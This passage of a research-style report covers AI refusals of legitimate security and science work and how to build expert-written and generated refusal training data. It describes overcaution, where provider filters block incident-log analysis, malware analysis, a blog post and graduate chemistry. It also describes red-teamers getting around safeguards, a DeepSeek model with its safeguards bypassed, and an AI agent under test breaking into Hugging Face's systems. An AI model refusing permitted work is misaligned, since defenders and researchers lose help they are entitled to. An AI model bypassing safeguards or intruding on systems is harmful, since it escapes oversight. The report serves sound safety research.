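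In July 2026, an AI agent whose abilities OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company tried to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events with leading commercial models, but the providers' filters blocked the requests because the logs contained real attack commands. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, the blocked requests were to Claude Opus and Fable.

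Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model it ran on its own computers, and finished in hours work that usually takes days. The company advised other defenders to have such a model ready before an incident, but added that its experience was not an argument against safety measures.

The incident prompted wider criticism. In *The safety penalty*, published by Cisco's security research group Talos, Bianco (2026) argued that refusals slow defenders down while attackers choose models that don't refuse. He advised security teams to track how often their models refuse and to keep a fallback.

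Others complained that Fable rejected more ordinary work. Valentina Palmiotti, a researcher at IBM X-Force, said it rejected anything even loosely related to security, including reading a blog post. TechCrunch quoted her in a June report, reproduced in Powered by AI's *Cybersecurity researchers aren’t happy about the guardrails on Anthropic’s Fable* (2026).

In *Fuck your AI safeguards* (techtipsy, 2026), posted in November, a product engineer describes asking Claude Code to look for security problems in his own product. It found one that needed a one-line fix, and then a safeguard stopped the work. He also objects to verified access as a remedy because of the wait, the identity check and the loss of data-retention exemptions.

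Anthropic had already explained that many of these blocks were deliberate. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) states that the company made the filters' safety margin much larger for this model than for earlier ones, although it knew this would frustrate users.

Anthropic then tightened the filters after Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Less capable models could do the same, and Anthropic described the work as routine defence, but it still trained a new filter that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time. It acknowledged that the new filter flags more harmless coding and debugging.

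Some of the blocked work was on Anthropic's list of benign uses. Anthropic's description of Fable 5's filters lists log analysis, incident response, malware reverse engineering and fixing known flaws, and says that blocks of such work are likely false positives. Yet in October, Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* warned that filters may interrupt malware analysis for users without verified access. Anthropic also acknowledges that verification does not remove every block.

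OpenAI has similarly said that its safeguards may affect security professionals while it adjusts them. It expects verified access to GPT-5.5 to cover most defensive work, including malware analysis, but says authorised penetration testing may need a more specialised level of access.

As in biology, the complaints show which kinds of work the safeguards block, but not how often. Some critics also have a stake in the outcome, since security companies benefit from looser limits on offensive work. In InternetUA's *Штучний інтелект все частіше відмовляється допомогти у питаннях кібербезпеки* (2026), a Ukrainian report on AI refusals, Chris Anley, chief scientist at the security company NCC Group, defends some of that work on the grounds that it is almost impossible to confirm that a flaw is dangerous without trying to reproduce it.

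### Missing data or missing context

The pattern partly matches the one in biology. In both fields, provider filters cause many refusals, and practical work is refused more often than explanation. Providers have also been deliberately cautious in both, even more so in biology, where Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all queries blocked. In cybersecurity, however, even explanation can be blocked, as Claude Opus 5.5's refusals of analysis requests show.

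The difficulty in cybersecurity probably comes more from missing context about the user than from missing training data. Anthropic says that whether exploit development or penetration testing is legitimate or harmful depends on who is doing it and with what authorisation. It therefore expected to block such work on Fable 5 until it could better limit access to trusted users. More expert-written examples wouldn't help a model tell testers from intruders when both send the same words. Asking users to state their purpose doesn't solve the problem either, because the same stated purpose made one model refuse more safe requests and another answer more risky ones.

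But missing context is a poor explanation for the failure to distinguish between proofs of concept. The experts usually agreed on which demonstrations were risky without knowing who wanted them, so the request and the software contained much of the necessary information. Missing context also doesn't explain why a filter would block someone from reading a blog post. These errors could come from thin training data, a deliberately wide safety margin, or both.

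A developer could separate the two by checking the filter's internal scores, which outsiders can't see. If risky demonstrations score clearly higher than harmless ones, the filter can already tell them apart, and the developer could reduce wrongful refusals by moving the threshold. If the scores overlap heavily, moving the threshold would reduce one kind of error only by increasing the other, and expert-labelled examples of risky and harmless demonstrations would be worth the cost.

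## How to obtain realistic requests from specialists

OpenAI and Anthropic have worked with subject-matter experts since at least 2023, but mostly to test models rather than to collect refusal training data. Developers need to use separate requests for testing and training, because a model's response to a request it has trained on no longer shows how it would treat a new one. Training examples also need a preferred response, which is optional for test requests.

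### What OpenAI and Anthropic have done with specialists

GPT-4 is the clearest case of expert data reaching refusal training. Before releasing the model in March 2023, OpenAI asked more than 50 experts in fields including cybersecurity, biological risk and international security to attack it. OpenAI then used their recommendations and data in training, and collected extra data to improve refusals of requests about making dangerous chemicals. In one published example, an early version answered an expert's request of this kind and the released version declined it. OpenAI also changed other parts of the safety training, so the example doesn't show how much the expert data contributed.

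The experts spent some of their time measuring what GPT-4 knew. One tester said she spent about 10 hours with it, mostly on a "non-safety" version, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *What happened when WMD experts tried to make the GPT-4 AI do bad things* (2023). Such a session can reveal a dangerous ability without producing any requests for refusal training.

Anthropic's *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (2023) describes more than 150 hours of work with biosecurity experts over six months. The experts learned to converse with the model, get around its safeguards and assess its answers, and Anthropic developed quantitative tests of the model's abilities. Anthropic also found that simple changes to training helped the model distinguish harmful from harmless biology, but did not say whether the experts' requests were part of that training.

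In June 2025, OpenAI wrote that trainers with master's degrees and doctorates in biology had helped create and validate its evaluation data. A month later, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) described a specialist red-teaming campaign on a model that can browse the web and run software. The 16 red-teamers, who all had doctorates relevant to biosafety, made 179 submissions, each with one or more conversations. They considered 110 unsafe and flagged the other 69 as safe but worth a second look, including 25 wrongful refusals. Only 16 of the 179 exceeded OpenAI's internal risk thresholds. Specialists can therefore find both unsafe responses and wrongful refusals in one campaign, if asked to report both.

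The specialists' requests from the campaign then became a test set. Without its filters, the model gave unsafe responses to 12.1% of them, compared with 3.1% of a sample of risky requests resembling real traffic. The older o4-mini model gave unsafe responses to 22.1% of the specialists' requests and 9.5% of the sample. The specialists were also experienced attackers, so their subject knowledge may explain only part of the difference.

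| Programme | What the specialists did | Documented use |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-4 (2023) | Attacked the model before release | Testing and refusal training |
| Anthropic, biosecurity (2023) | Probed the model for over 150 hours | Testing |
| OpenAI, biology (2025) | Created and validated data | Testing |
| OpenAI, ChatGPT agent (2025) | Helped define the threat and attacked the model | Testing, repairs and the policy categories used in training |

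### Define the threat and the policy line

BioTIER, the biology test by Marshall and colleagues, is a detailed example of how to have specialists write requests. It was built for evaluation, but a developer could collect training data by following the same steps. The team first defined three levels of risk, then divided each level into themes and described the mechanisms and methods that each theme covers. Several outside groups helped with this scheme, including the research organisations RAND and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience.

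A developer can decide which subjects need the most requests by asking where an attacker would need help. For ChatGPT agent, OpenAI and outside experts mapped the route from an idea to an attack with a known virus. They called a step critical if it was essential to the attack, different kinds of attacker would all face it, and AI could play a central part in completing it. They considered both novices and trained biologists as possible attackers, so there is reason to collect requests at both levels.

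Anthropic also asked how accurate a model's answers must be, and how often, before they become dangerous. Harm often requires many correct pieces of information, so a series of unremarkable answers may matter more than a single alarming one.

Experts can identify a danger, but the company has to decide how its model should respond. OpenAI sorted biology into weaponization, high-risk dual-use work and low-risk explanation. It trained its agent to refuse all help with weaponization and to withhold detailed, actionable help on dual-use topics.

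The scheme resembles BioTIER's, but the two differ on which requests to answer. OpenAI planned to give vetted customers detailed answers to dual-use requests, including those about modifying organisms that can reproduce. Marshall and colleagues would deny even most verified researchers access to their highest level, which includes deliberately changing the range of hosts a virus can infect. The same request from a vaccine laboratory could therefore need opposite labels under the two policies.

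When a policy is vague, the people who apply it disagree. Before recruiting anyone, the developer can have three members of its policy staff separately label 30 sample requests, then rewrite the rules wherever their labels differ. A missing subject is harder to notice, and BioTIER's near-universal blind spot shows how serious one could be. One sign of a missing subject is that specialists keep proposing requests that fit none of the themes, so the developer should allow such proposals.

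### Recruit and vet the writers

BioTIER's 15 writers all had doctorates and knew virology, microbiology, biosecurity or another relevant field. They wrote 542 requests, an average of 36 each. But a doctorate alone is a poor guide to which topics someone can write about. A virologist may know little about crop diseases, and a chemist who designs drugs may never have run a factory process. The developer should recruit at least two people for each theme so that one can review the other's requests.

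If a few people write most of the requests, as about 50 crowdworkers did for Anthropic's 2022 collection, the model may learn their habits instead of the subject. Limiting each person's share to, say, 10% reduces this risk. Reviewers can also try to guess who wrote each request. If they are often right, the styles are too distinctive.

OpenAI found that most expert red-teamers lack knowledge of biological risk and may not be able to judge whether an answer is harmful, while most biologists have little experience of exploiting models. It therefore paired the two groups for its most sophisticated tests. A refusal training set mainly needs requests that practitioners would naturally make, so biologists can write most of it alone. Pairs are more useful for requests that disguise a harmful purpose.

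Vetting should cover each candidate's identity, work history and reasons for taking part, as well as any duty to an employer or government that limits what they may write. Weak vetting could give the wrong person access to a dangerous collection, but very strict vetting may leave only people from one or two institutions. The developer can detect this narrowing by comparing the people who applied with those who took part.

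Writers who try their requests on a live model may also need accounts that are protected from bans. During the ChatGPT agent campaign, OpenAI experimented with sending two days of the red-teamers' traffic through its normal enforcement process. Staff reviewed and banned the accounts of everyone who had been active. The safeguard worked as intended, but an outside specialist without an agreement could lose access mid-project.

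### Brief them to write harmless requests as well

A good brief explains the policy, assigns themes and asks for requests that a colleague might really make. Marshall and colleagues varied four features so that models couldn't rely on superficial wording:

- **Directness:** an open question, or one inside a research scenario.
- **Length:** a single sentence, or several paragraphs of background.
- **Tone:** academic, casual, curious, urgent or hypothetical.
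- **Type of help:** a protocol, an explanation, troubleshooting, references or health advice.

Some requests also leave out the name of the organism, so a model can't recognise the danger by looking for a notorious pathogen.

Without guidance, specialists may write exam questions, which test knowledge but don't resemble requests from real work. They may also write requests that openly state a malicious motive. A useful check for the second problem comes from a FAR.AI test of safeguards, in which Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026, *AI Security Leaderboard*) asked whether someone could make a request sound benign without changing its content. If deleting one sentence about the user's motive leaves an ordinary question, only the motive was dangerous. Such a request may still belong in the dataset, but it teaches a model little about hazardous technical content.

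The same writers should also produce harmless requests that closely resemble the hazardous ones. For example, a chemist who writes a request about increasing production of a tightly controlled compound could write another about increasing production of an ordinary drug ingredient, with a similar temperature log and question. If other people write the harmless requests later, the two sets will probably differ in length, vocabulary and detail as well as hazard. A model could then learn to refuse requests because they are written in the specialists' style.

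BioTIER itself has some of this weakness, because its harmless requests are generally shorter, less unusual and more conceptual than its hazardous ones. Marshall and colleagues attribute this mostly to the close-to-boundary questions, which make up 10 of the 24 harmless themes and treat risky subjects at a high level.

That design suits a test of whether models answer basic questions, but training data needs a closer match between the two halves. A developer can check this by training a simple classifier that uses only length, detail and practicality. If half of the requests are hazardous, guessing would sort 50% correctly. If the classifier sorts 80% correctly, the writers need to make the two halves more alike.

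### Write the requests

BioTIER's experts wrote every request by hand. Specialists on a deadline may be tempted to have a language model write theirs, which would defeat the purpose of hiring them. Repeated openings and similar sentence structures across different writers suggest that this has happened. The developer can discourage it by paying for time instead of finished requests, and by asking each writer to explain in a sentence when a practitioner would need the answer.

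Writers can also put too much hazardous detail into a request. A troubleshooting question may include a working procedure as background, which makes the request itself dangerous to store. The brief should tell writers to leave out hazardous detail that isn't needed to show what the user wants, and to ask a named person before continuing if they are unsure.

BioTIER records each request's risk level, theme, type of organism and apparent skill, among other things. Marshall and colleagues keep a separate label for organisms and toxins on official control lists, so a company can change its rule for those without rewriting the dataset. Training data would also benefit from a record of the writer, the policy version and the reason for the label. Without the reason, nobody can tell later whether a refusal label came from a real hazard or an old rule.

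The developer should decide at this stage which requests are for training and which are for testing. A random split would put the same writers and themes in both sets, so a model could do well on the test by learning a writer's habits. Reserving some writers and themes entirely for testing would give a better estimate of how the model handles specialists it hasn't encountered.

### Review them and record disagreement

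Every BioTIER request went through three rounds of expert review, and the team included it only by consensus. At least two experts from different organisations checked each of the roughly 4,000 multiple-choice questions on hazardous knowledge in *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024). Choosing experts from different organisations is sensible because close colleagues may share assumptions about what is dangerous or routine.

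Requiring every reviewer to approve a request filters out more flawed requests but also loses more good ones. Suppose each of three reviewers would approve a good request 90% of the time and a flawed one 20% of the time, and they decide independently. All three would approve 73% of the good requests (0.9³) and only 0.8% of the flawed ones (0.2³). The rejected good requests would probably include many borderline ones, which are some of the most useful for training. If reviewers agree about almost everything in the final set, the borderline requests may be missing.

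The FAR.AI project shows where experts are likely to disagree. Timm and colleagues had a language model draft technical requests in five fields and selected 180 for expert review. Two experts rated each one on whether it made scientific sense, whether it was harmful beyond ordinary dual-use concerns, and whether it could sound benign. The experts largely agreed in biology, cybersecurity, and radiological and nuclear threats. In chemistry and explosives, they partly disagreed about scientific sense and harm, although both usually gave at least a medium rating.

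The researchers suggest that chemical and explosive procedures overlap more directly with teaching, industry and safety work, so harmful intent is harder to infer when nobody states it. This is plausible, but each request had only two raters, so some of the disagreement could also come from differences between those individual raters.

Timm and colleagues were partly reassured because the models judged almost all of these requests harmful and refused them when nobody tried to bypass the safeguards. They also counted an attack as successful only if it worked on at least 75% of the requests in a field, so a few doubtful requests would matter little. These checks are reasonable for a test of safeguards, but they would be poor grounds for labelling training data, because a model may refuse a legitimate chemistry request, which is the error that the new data should correct.

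The right response depends on the subject of the disagreement:

| Reviewers disagree about | Likely cause | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the request makes technical sense | A flaw in the request, or a reviewer outside their speciality | Ask someone from the exact subfield |
| How much harm the answer could do | Real uncertainty about the danger | Keep both ratings and reasons, and leave the request out of training until someone resolves it |
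| Whether the policy allows an answer | An unclear rule | Have the policy's owner decide and rewrite the rule |

Experts will still disagree about some requests. Marshall and colleagues acknowledge that experts judge subjectively where danger begins. OpenAI likewise says that experts lack full consensus on dual-use technologies, so its policy errs on the conservative side. It considers wrongful refusals of harmless requests the more likely outcome. A developer that makes the same choice should label the resulting refusals as policy decisions, so that it can find and change them when the policy changes.

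### Find the gaps and write again

After approving the first set, the BioTIER team checked how well the requests covered the themes, types of organism and styles in its plan. This check included the Gemini models' ratings of skill, detail, creativity and practicality. Experts then wrote more requests to fill the gaps, and these went through the same review and analysis.

In the finished set, every controlled organism or toxin on the team's list appears in at least two requests. Coverage of the 29 hazardous themes is less even, ranging from 5 to 32 requests per theme. Five requests are too few to measure how well a model handles a theme.

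Coverage analysis can find empty categories but not ones nobody thought of. The developer could ask a specialist who had no part in the project to list the 20 requests that worry them most, then check how many fit the existing themes. Specialists should also rate the level of skill shown in a sample of the dataset's requests.

### Store the collection securely

The need for secrecy affects every earlier step, because an attacker could learn what to ask from a collection of realistic hazardous requests. Anthropic gave its biosecurity experts a purpose-built secure interface and recommended working with trusted third parties. Marshall and colleagues share BioTIER data with organisations that ask for it and have a record in AI safety research. They also keep a set of requests hidden. If a model does much better on the shared requests than on the hidden ones, its developer may have trained on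 the shared set, deliberately or by accident.

The WMDP questions had to be safe enough to publish. Li and colleagues therefore asked about knowledge close to the most dangerous material, such as an earlier stage of research, a neighbouring topic or one component of a weapon. They then removed sensitive questions in several steps:

1. Experts flagged questions that they considered sensitive, and the team dropped these at once.
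2. Two more experts checked every biology and chemistry question, since most of the concern was about those fields.
3. Outside lawyers helped the team check the whole set against US export controls.

Filtering like this could leave a set too mild to be useful. To check this, Li and colleagues kept 122 sensitive biology questions private and tested two open models on them. Each model was about as accurate on the private questions as on the public ones, before and after the researchers used a technique to remove dangerous knowledge. The milder public questions therefore seem to be a reasonable substitute for the sensitive ones when measuring knowledge.

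The result may not carry over to refusals. Knowledge of one topic tends to come with knowledge of neighbouring topics, but refusal training has to teach a model the boundary between them. If all the requests from just beyond the policy line are missing, the training data doesn't show where that line is. A developer may therefore need to keep some sensitive requests in a more secure system that logs everyone who opens them, instead of deleting them.

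### When the specialists cannot share their material

Government nuclear experts face a harder problem, because much of what they know is secret. In April 2024, Anthropic began working with the US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), part of the Department of Energy, to assess what its models could reveal about nuclear weapons. They later built a classifier that sorts nuclear conversations into concerning and benign. Anthropic describes the process:

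1. NNSA staff attacked Claude models in a secure environment for a year.
2. They wrote a list of warning signs at a level of classification that allowed them to share it with the company.
3. Anthropic turned the list into a classifier.
4. It generated hundreds of artificial test requests, starting from examples that the NNSA provided.
5. The NNSA checked whether the classifier's scores matched the correct labels, and Anthropic used its comments to improve the classifier before repeating the test.

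The agency kept its secrets, and Anthropic did not have to hand over users' conversations. An Anthropic spokesperson said the company used artificial requests for privacy reasons, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk of nuclear weapons*.

In preliminary tests, the classifier detected 94.8% of the requests about nuclear weapons and raised no false alarms. Its overall accuracy was 96.2%. Its only errors were harmful requests it missed, so these figures imply that about 73% of the test requests were harmful (3.8% / 5.2% = 0.73). FedScoop reports a total of more than 300 requests, which would make only about 80 of them benign. With no false alarms in 80 requests, the true false-alarm rate could still be almost 4% by the rule of three.

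Even a much lower false alarm rate could matter. If the classifier screened 10,000 harmless nuclear conversations and 10 harmful ones, a 1% rate would produce 100 false alarms and nine or ten correct ones. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) points out that providers can struggle to distinguish a legitimate nuclear researcher from someone trying to build a bomb.

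Anthropic deployed the classifier on part of Claude's traffic. When events in the Middle East brought nuclear weapons into the news, it falsely flagged some conversations that were only about those events. A later review stage, which summarised several flagged conversations together, correctly identified them as harmless. Anthropic concluded that real conversations often fall into grey areas that artificial ones don't capture well. The classifier also caught deliberately concerning requests from the company's own red-teamers, who didn't know it was running.

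This classifier monitors traffic, but a developer could adapt the method for refusal training. Experts would describe the signs of danger, the developer's staff would write requests from the description, and the experts would correct the labels. These requests would probably lack the working context that only a practitioner would think to include, so this method is best kept for subjects where specialists can't write the requests themselves.

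### What 500 requests might cost

The WMDP benchmark cost more than $200,000 to develop, according to Li and colleagues, or at least about $50 for each of its roughly 4,000 questions. Realistic requests would probably cost more, because they need working context and harmless counterparts, which multiple-choice questions do not. Much of the expense in any such project is time. Anthropic estimated that subject and model experts together need more than 100 hours to understand a model's abilities in a single field.

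The budget below covers 250 hazardous and 250 harmless requests. Its hours and rates are invented. It assumes that the specialists write 600 drafts in two rounds and that reviewers reject one in six.

| Work | Assumption | Hours | Hourly rate | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threat and policy line | 4 specialists, 20 hours each | 80 | $150 | $12,000 |
| Recruiting and vetting | 1 coordinator | 80 | $80 | $6,400 |
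| Briefing and practice | 12 specialists, 5 hours each | 60 | $150 | $9,000 |
| Writing | 600 drafts, 45 minutes each | 450 | $150 | $67,500 |
| Review | 3 specialists, 10 minutes each per draft | 300 | $150 | $45,000 |
| Settling disagreements | 90 drafts, 3 specialists, 20 minutes each | 90 | $150 | $13,500 |
| Coverage analysis | 1 coordinator | 40 | $80 | $3,200 |
| Legal and export-control review | 1 lawyer | 30 | $400 | $12,000 |
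| Secure storage and access | 1 administrator | 100 | $80 | $8,000 |
| **Total** | | **1,230** | | **$176,600** |

Each finished request costs about $353. At the rates Anthropic paid on Mechanical Turk in 2022, 500 crowdworker conversations would have cost $750 to $950.

The total cost depends heavily on the rejection rate. If reviewers rejected half of the drafts, the specialists would have to write 1,000, and the extra writing and review would raise the total to $251,600. A trial with five requests per writer would reveal a high rejection rate before the developer had spent most of the money.

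Leaving out the 250 harmless requests would save about $56,000 in writing and review, which is just under a third of the total, because most of the other costs would remain. Adding 500 preferred responses for training would raise the total by $37,500 if a specialist spent half an hour on each, or 250 hours in all.

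## How to extend a small expert set with generated requests

Specialists can write a few hundred requests for a refusal dataset, but developers often train on tens of thousands. At the budgeted cost above of about $353 each, 20,000 expert-written requests would cost about $7 million, so developers have language models write most of the examples.

*Constitutional AI* used a model in 2022 to generate more requests from a set written by crowdworkers, which contained little specialist material. Models now know much more science, and developers can give them expert-written requests or rules to start from, so they may be able to supply the expertise that the crowdworkers lacked.

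### What models know and what they can write

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4 scored 74.2% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Most crowdworkers would probably have done much worse. But a model that can answer exam questions may still fail to predict what a chemist would ask on an ordinary working day.

The most direct evidence on writing such requests comes from finance, medicine and law. *ExpGuard* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) built training data for a filter in these fields. It collected technical terms from Wikipedia and kept 2,646 that could appear in a harmful request. GPT-4o then wrote harmful requests around each term, using the Wikipedia summary as background. One example is a request for ways to hide high "haircuts" in asset valuations, which sounds harmless to anyone who doesn't know that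 a haircut is a reduction in an asset's value to allow for risk.

Three models from different companies labelled each request, and the team kept a request only if at least two gave it the same category of harm. Colleagues with banking experience then checked the financial part of the test set. Their labels agreed closely with the models' (a kappa of 0.89), although they were correcting existing labels, which tends to raise agreement. No specialists checked the medical or legal parts.

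The finished filter scored 93.3 on the test set using F1, a measure that penalises both missed hazards and false alarms. It scored 85.3 when trained without the specialist examples. Generated requests can therefore teach a filter useful technical vocabulary.

They are weaker evidence that a model can write like a practitioner, because the same process produced the training and test requests. The filter could also have learned to recognise a difference in style, since GPT-4o wrote the harmful requests from instructions about risk, while the harmless ones came from turning Wikipedia articles into questions.

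Some of the labels are also doubtful. One of the paper's examples of a harmful request is a question about arbitrage betting, which means profiting from different odds at different bookmakers. According to the accompanying explanation, this isn't always illegal. A model trained to refuse such questions would wrongly refuse some requests.

### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic has used generated data to train provider filters against chemical weapons and other weapons of mass destruction. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe the process:

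1. Staff write a constitution, which here means a list of rules for permitted and forbidden content. The rules permit explaining high-school chemistry, for example, and forbid help with purifying restricted chemicals.
2. A model trained to be helpful without safety limits writes requests that cover the rules, then writes harmful and harmless answers to them.
3. Another model finds and removes any refusals.
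4. Further processing translates, rewords and otherwise varies the examples.
5. The team adds harmless material from outside contractors and trains one classifier to screen requests and another to screen answers.

A developer could also use the first four steps to produce requests for refusal training, but would then need a preferred response to each one. The developer should also count how many of the generator's refusals it removes from each theme. If the generator refuses most often on the most sensitive subjects, removing its refusals could leave those subjects with few examples.

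In automated tests with chemical-weapons questions, attacks succeeded 86% of the time against the model alone and 4.4% with the filter, according to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*. The filter added 23.7% to the cost of running the model and blocked another 0.38% of ordinary conversations, or 19 in a sample of 5,000.

As the table shows, an earlier prototype was far too strict. The last two rows come from Cunningham and colleagues, who trained their filters on data generated by the same method.

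| Filter | Subject of the rules | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|
| Prototype | Weapons of mass destruction | About 44% |
| Improved version | Weapons of mass destruction | About 1.74% |
| Improved version | Chemical weapons only | 0.38% more than without the filter |
| First-generation design, tested again for the 2026 paper | Weapons of mass destruction | 0.073% |
| 2026 production system | Weapons of mass destruction | 0.050% |

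The first two rows are the fairest comparison for the early improvement because they cover the same subject. Sharma and colleagues had greatly expanded the list of permitted content, but they also changed the thresholds and the training data, so the improvement can't all be attributed to the new rules.

In a separate, more direct test of the rules for permitted content, Sharma and colleagues included examples generated from those rules, and the classifiers' robustness to attacks improved by more than 40%. These harmless examples probably help because developers set the threshold by how many harmless requests they are willing to block. If the filter confuses harmless and harmful requests, developers have to raise the threshold, and more attacks get through.

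### What the filters did to specialist chemistry

The averages understate how often specialists' questions are wrongly blocked. The chemical-weapons filter wrongly blocked 1.5% of chemistry questions from MMLU, a broad academic test, but 26.05% of the graduate-level chemistry questions in GPQA. In a sample of 1,000 real chatbot conversations about chemistry, the model refused 3.6% and the filter blocked another 3.4%.

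Sharma and colleagues think the classifier was not capable enough to understand difficult chemistry. Larger classifiers generally made fewer such errors at the same level of robustness, which supports this explanation.

The rules may also have contributed. The chemistry they permit is mostly the kind found in schools, homes and everyday products, such as cooking, batteries and soap, so a model following them would generate few of the harmless requests that research chemists make. To test this explanation, a developer could add rules for research chemistry and train the same classifier again. Sharma and colleagues report early experiments suggesting that adding rules for topics the filter wrongly blocked could reduce false alarms.

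The 2026 system screens every conversation with a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations, and sends only suspicious conversations to a larger classifier. Because the probe costs so little to run, the whole system adds only about 1% to running costs and is about 40 times cheaper than the researchers' first new design. Testers also found fewer serious weaknesses, about 0.005 per thousand attempts compared with 0.019 for the first-generation design.

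Anthropic describes the refusal rate of 0.05% as an 87% drop from the original 0.38%. But when Cunningham and colleagues retested the first-generation design, its refusal rate was only 0.073%, so the new rate is about 32% lower. Much of the 87% drop probably came from other changes, such as stricter limits on wrongful blocks when setting the thresholds.

The low overall refusal rate is also weak evidence about how often specialists are refused. If one conversation in 1,000 concerned research chemistry, a filter that blocked half of those and nothing else would refuse only 0.05% of all traffic. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the other classifiers they compared it with. They suggest generating examples near the boundary between permitted and forbidden content as a next step.

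A later update to Claude Fable 5 shows that specialists can miss out on an overall improvement. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that it had cut biology-related switches to a weaker model by about 85% and expected far fewer on everyday health and educational questions. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that dual-use work such as virology and toxicology was still off limits.

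### Generating matched sets

Examples near the boundary are the hardest to generate. Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *OpenSafeIntent*, tried to do this with matched sets in which the task and the level of detail stay the same while the user's intent changes. They made the sets for testing, but a developer could generate training requests in the same way. An invented example shows the idea:

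| Intent | Request |
|---|---|
| Benign | I run our office network and have approval to audit it. How can I find accounts with weak passwords? |
| Dual-use | How can I find accounts with weak passwords on an office network? |
| Malicious | How can I find accounts with weak passwords on an office network so I can read my colleagues' email? |

The collection has 805 prompts in 115 sets. Each set contains these three versions and four rewordings of the dual-use version. GPT-5.4 wrote the prompts and Claude Sonnet 4.6 checked them.

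The researchers started with harmful prompts from an existing dataset, PKU-SafeRLHF. The two models independently wrote a short summary of each prompt's topic and classified the kind of harm and the kind of help requested. The researchers kept only the prompts on which the models agreed, then had GPT-5.4 propose new topics for rare combinations of harm and help. For each topic, GPT-5.4 first stated the task in neutral terms and then wrote the three versions.

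GPT-5.4 often made the dual-use version too malicious or too benign, so Claude Sonnet 4.6 classified the intent of every prompt, and the researchers sent faulty sets back to GPT-5.4. GPT-5.4 rewrote one prompt at a time so that correcting the dual-use version didn't change the other two. The researchers discarded any set that still failed, then checked that the versions in each remaining set matched in task and detail.

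This check is a sensible way to correct obvious mistakes, but it replaces one model's judgment with another's. If both models wrongly label a routine laboratory task as suspicious, the check will miss the error. Sharma and colleagues had a related problem when they used a model to generate attacks and supposedly harmless requests for their training data. The harmless requests were so close to the forbidden content that they made the data noisier, and the team left this material out of the chemical-weapons filter. Developers should therefore spend most of their specialists' time on generated requests near the policy line.

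Four computer science undergraduates checked the finished sets. They judged 97.8% of the dual-use prompts valid and thought the prompts sounded human 92.8% of the time. Computer science students can tell whether a request has both a harmless and a harmful reading, but probably not whether a toxicologist would ask it. Uppaal and colleagues acknowledge that specialised fields may need prompts designed by experts.

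Another limitation of the sets for refusal training is that only the intent changes. A model trained on them could learn to react to a stated purpose, which an attacker can leave out. The training data would also need sets in which the purpose stays the same and the hazard changes, as in the protein-design tasks by Weidener and colleagues.

The rewordings may be the most useful part for a developer who already has expert requests. On average, the 20 tested models answered all five wordings safely for 53% of dual-use prompts and all five unsafely for 21%. For the other 25%, the result depended on the wording, although some of these differences could be due to chance. Training on rewordings of an expert's request could therefore make a model more consistent, and the rewordings keep the expert's technical content.

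### A weak generator and a reviewed one

A request can cover a technical subject and use alarming words without being expert-level. Banerjee, Layek and colleagues created TechHazardQA, a set of about 7,745 harmful questions on seven technical subjects, for *How (un)ethical are instruction-centric responses of LLMs?* (2024). They generated questions with a small Mistral model, using what they call very simple prompts, then removed the harmless ones by hand.

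The set has 1,091 questions on biology and genetic engineering, about twice as many as the whole of BioTIER. But their most common terms include "rogue AI", "cloned embryos", "designer babies" and "false heir", which are more typical of thrillers than of laboratory work. As with ALERT, counting the questions by subject would not reveal this problem.

Banerjee and colleagues were studying whether models give more harmful answers when asked for pseudocode (an outline of a program) instead of ordinary text, so they didn't need realistic questions from biologists. Three engineering undergraduates judged a sample of the answers and agreed with GPT-4 in 97.5% of cases, but neither the students nor GPT-4 could be relied on to spot questions a biologist would find absurd.

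Timm and colleagues at FAR.AI took more care with the 180 technical requests for their test of safeguards. They divided five fields into 30 subjects and wrote a short description and two example requests for each subject. They then used a DeepSeek model with its safeguards bypassed to draft 15 requests per subject, or 450 in total.

The model revised its drafts up to three times to remove stated motives, filler and anything with an obvious legitimate use. Three other models rated how technically sound and how clearly harmful each draft was, and the researchers reviewed any disagreements. The researchers then chose six requests per subject for the specialists to review, and the specialists suggested changes to those that fell short. Some disagreement remained in chemistry and explosives.

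The experts' share of this work costs much less than having them write requests from scratch. Two experts who each spent ten minutes rating each of 180 requests would need 60 hours in total. At the $150 an hour assumed in the budget above, that is $9,000, or $50 per request. This excludes their revisions and most of the other work in that budget, so the real saving would be smaller.

The result is probably much better than TechHazardQA for biology, but it isn't ready to use as training data. Timm and colleagues avoided dual-use requests and wrote no harmless counterparts. By removing filler, they may also have removed background that a practitioner would normally include. The specialists saw only requests on subjects the team had already chosen, so they had little chance to add a danger that nobody had considered.

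For refusal training, a developer could ask specialists to write the first hazardous and harmless requests, have a model produce variations, and then ask the specialists to correct a sample of them. Anthropic divided the work in a similar way for its nuclear classifier.

### Checks before training

The developer can run a blind comparison by mixing 100 generated requests with 100 expert-written ones on the same themes and asking specialists to identify the generated ones. Guessing would be right about 50% of the time, and with 200 requests, a score of up to about 57% could easily be due to chance. The specialists should also give reasons. If they point to an unnaturally tidy style, better instructions to the generator may help. If they point to equipment that nobody would use for the task, the generator probably doesn't have the knowledge it needs.

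A convincing request can still have the wrong label, so the specialists should also label a sample without seeing the intended label. Even if they find no errors in 300 requests, the true error rate could be as high as 1% by the rule of three, which would mean 100 wrong labels in a set of 10,000. This check also can't reveal a missing subject, because the specialists judge only the requests they are given.

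**Duplicate rate.** Uppaal and colleagues removed prompts that scored above 0.7 on Rouge-L, which measures how many words two texts share in the same order. Take these three harmless questions:

- Why did my reaction yield fall after scale-up?
- Why did my product yield drop after scale-up?
- What explains the lower output in our pilot reactor?

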